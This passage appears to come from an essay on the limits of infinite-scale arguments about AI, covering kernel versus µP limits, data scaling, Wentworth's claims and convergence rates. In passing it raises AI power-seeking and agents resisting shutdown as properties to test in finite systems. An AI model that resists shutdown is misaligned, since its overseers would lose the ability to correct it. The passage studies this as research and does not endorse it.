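The kernel limit and µP both send width to infinity, but they hold different quantities fixed. A limit can also depend on how the data grow relative to the parameters. With N parameters and D training examples, for example, the ratio N/(N + D) approaches 1 if N goes to infinity first, 0 if D does, and one half if the two grow equally. Simon and colleagues note that infinitely large models trained on a fixed dataset can fit it perfectly and do not show the usual scaling with model size. A theory of that scaling probably has to let parameters and data grow together, as developers do.

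"In the limit of scale" is also an incomplete description of future AI. Wentworth assumes that data and compute grow while the training objective remains pure prediction. That may suit a base model, but developers then train it on rewards, and the share of compute they devote to each stage can change. Context length, which he doesn't specify, can matter too, as it did for Liu and colleagues' model of planetary orbits. The doubtful choice in applying the power-seeking theorem was to treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal.

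A limit is also of little use unless we know how fast networks approach it. Scaling laws give that rate for average loss, but not for predictions in rare contexts. Richens and colleagues' theorem has an explicit error bound, but nobody knows how quickly training reduces an agent's failure rate.

Finally, experimenters have to test finite systems for the property the argument is about. Measuring training loss alone could not have exposed the kernel theory's main weakness, since both infinite-width limits can fit the training data. The weakness became clear when researchers looked at features, transfer to new tasks and improvement with more data. Similarly, a smooth loss curve does not show whether a network reasons like an ideal Bayesian, and a high score in a game does not show whether an agent resists shutdown.

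Wentworth's claim that networks will drop everyday concepts could be tested in this way if it came with an estimate of how much compute a network needs before it does better by simulating what lies beneath a concept than by using the concept and accepting the errors it causes. Researchers could then look for that change in small artificial worlds, where they can give networks more or less compute than the estimate.
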